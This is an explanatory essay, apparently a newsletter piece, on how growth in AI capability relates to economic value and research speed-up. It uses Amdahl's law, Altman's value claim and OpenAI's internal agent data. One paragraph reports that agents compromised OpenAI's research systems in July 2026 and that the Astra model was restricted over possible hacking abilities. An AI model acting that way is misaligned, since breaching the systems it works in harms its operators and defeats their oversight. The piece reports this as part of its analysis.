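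High reliability requirements can also hide progress. If nobody can check the result and mistakes are serious, people may not use an AI system even after its success rate rises from 50% to 90%. Long projects can hide progress too. Marcus points out that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects that last months or years.

### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, claims that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", meaning that the value grows faster than exponentially. He also claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus quotes both claims from his essay *Three Observations*.

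If intelligence is the base-10 logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. The values below are invented.

| Resources | Intelligence | Value, if growth is exponential | Value, if growth is super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 625 | 40,000 |

With exponential growth, each tenfold increase in spending in this example multiplies value by five, so value falls further behind spending at each step. If growth is super-exponential, the multiplier rises from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, and value eventually overtakes spending. If Altman is right, companies that keep investing ten times as much will eventually see it pay off, even if the early steps don't.

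The claim depends on how one measures intelligence. Compressing the upper part of the intelligence scale can turn an exponential curve into a super-exponential one, even if the models and their value stay the same. Defining intelligence by resources avoids this problem, but the formula then excludes improvements from better algorithms, so the claim is no longer really about intelligence.

Value also depends on demand. Notes from the Circus gives the example of a translator who earns less because of machine translation, although her abilities haven't changed. A model can also lose value when a competitor offers an equally good one for less. Altman's claim may hold for a time as AI crosses one threshold after another, but nobody has shown that it is a general law.

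### When the rest of the job sets the pace

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes eight of them go ten times as fast. Those eight hours shrink to 0.8, but the other two remain, so the job takes 2.8 hours and goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take two hours, so it could never go more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

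overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share goes.

After the tenfold improvement, the two slow hours make up 71% of the remaining time. Making the AI part a hundred times as fast instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the AI part at ten times and halving the two slow hours would raise it to 5.6, more than any further improvement to the AI part alone could achieve.

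OpenAI expects its own research to follow this pattern. In September it wrote that the tasks AI can least automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power for experiments is another limit, and it may matter more as the others disappear. Agents also still often needed help. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

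The formula also helps explain why employees report much larger gains than their companies achieve. Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold gain, while METR found that progress there had roughly doubled. Both could be true if, in a hypothetical split, AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged. Making that 55% infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2 times.

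Greater capability can itself slow a model's development and use. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down its training service and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, Astra-class models' use of computing for reinforcement learning had fallen by a further 59%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing, so the company kept using its chips but could use its most capable model less.

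### How the limit lifts

The limit rises when AI can do part of the slow work. The next table shows how much the limit depends on the share of slow work that remains.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit from this formula |

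If AI is already very fast at its own part of a job, a small extension of what it can do may produce a very large gain. Going from 95% to 99% of the job raises the limit fivefold, although a benchmark might show only a few more tasks solved. This is the best argument for expecting power to grow faster than capability, at least for a while, and one way Altman's claim could be temporarily true.

At OpenAI, agents have started to take over some of the slow work. Teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at solving these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. AI's contribution to ideas has grown more slowly. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex,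 the company's coding agent, and one said it had contributed key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all their main ideas. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

A company can also run more jobs side by side. If the two slow hours are spent waiting for a computer, a researcher can start another job in the meantime. Each job still takes at least two hours, but the number finished per day can rise more than fivefold if there are enough computers. Running jobs side by side doesn't help if a senior researcher has to spend those two hours reviewing the work, because that person can't review five projects at once.

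Sometimes people can remove the step. A mathematician may spend weeks checking a long proof by hand, but a program can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Finally, the formula compares new ways of doing a job with the old way, so it sets no limit on the value of work that nobody did before because it was too expensive. A laboratory may gain much more from testing 1,000 designs, which it could never afford before, than from testing its usual ten faster.

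### Which measures to watch together

Growth in capability overstates growth in power when tests leave out the messy parts of a job, when the improvement doesn't cross any threshold that matters to users, or when people and computers can't keep up with the work that AI produces. It understates growth in power when a modest improvement makes it worthwhile to delegate work to AI or removes the last slow step in a process. Power can also grow faster than capability when the price of using AI falls.

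One measure can't distinguish these cases, but pairs of measures can help.

| Measure | What to compare it with | What it may mean if only the first improves |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on benchmarks | Success rate and human interventions on real tasks | The tests don't represent the work |
| Speed of one step | Time to finish the whole project | Another step has become the limit |
| Best benchmark score | Cost of each piece of work that a customer accepts | The best model is too expensive or needs too much checking |
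| Time and money spent on agents | Amount of useful work completed | Agents are producing work that people discard |

These comparisons are most informative when the people, tasks and prices stay much the same. For example, OpenAI's success rates would be easier to interpret if the company also tested each new model on a fixed sample of tasks from March, which would separate improvement in the agents from changes in what researchers ask them to do.

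Outsiders can usually see only the measures in the left-hand column, because the others come from inside companies. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for publishing such data and says Google appears to be following. He criticises Anthropic for releasing much less.
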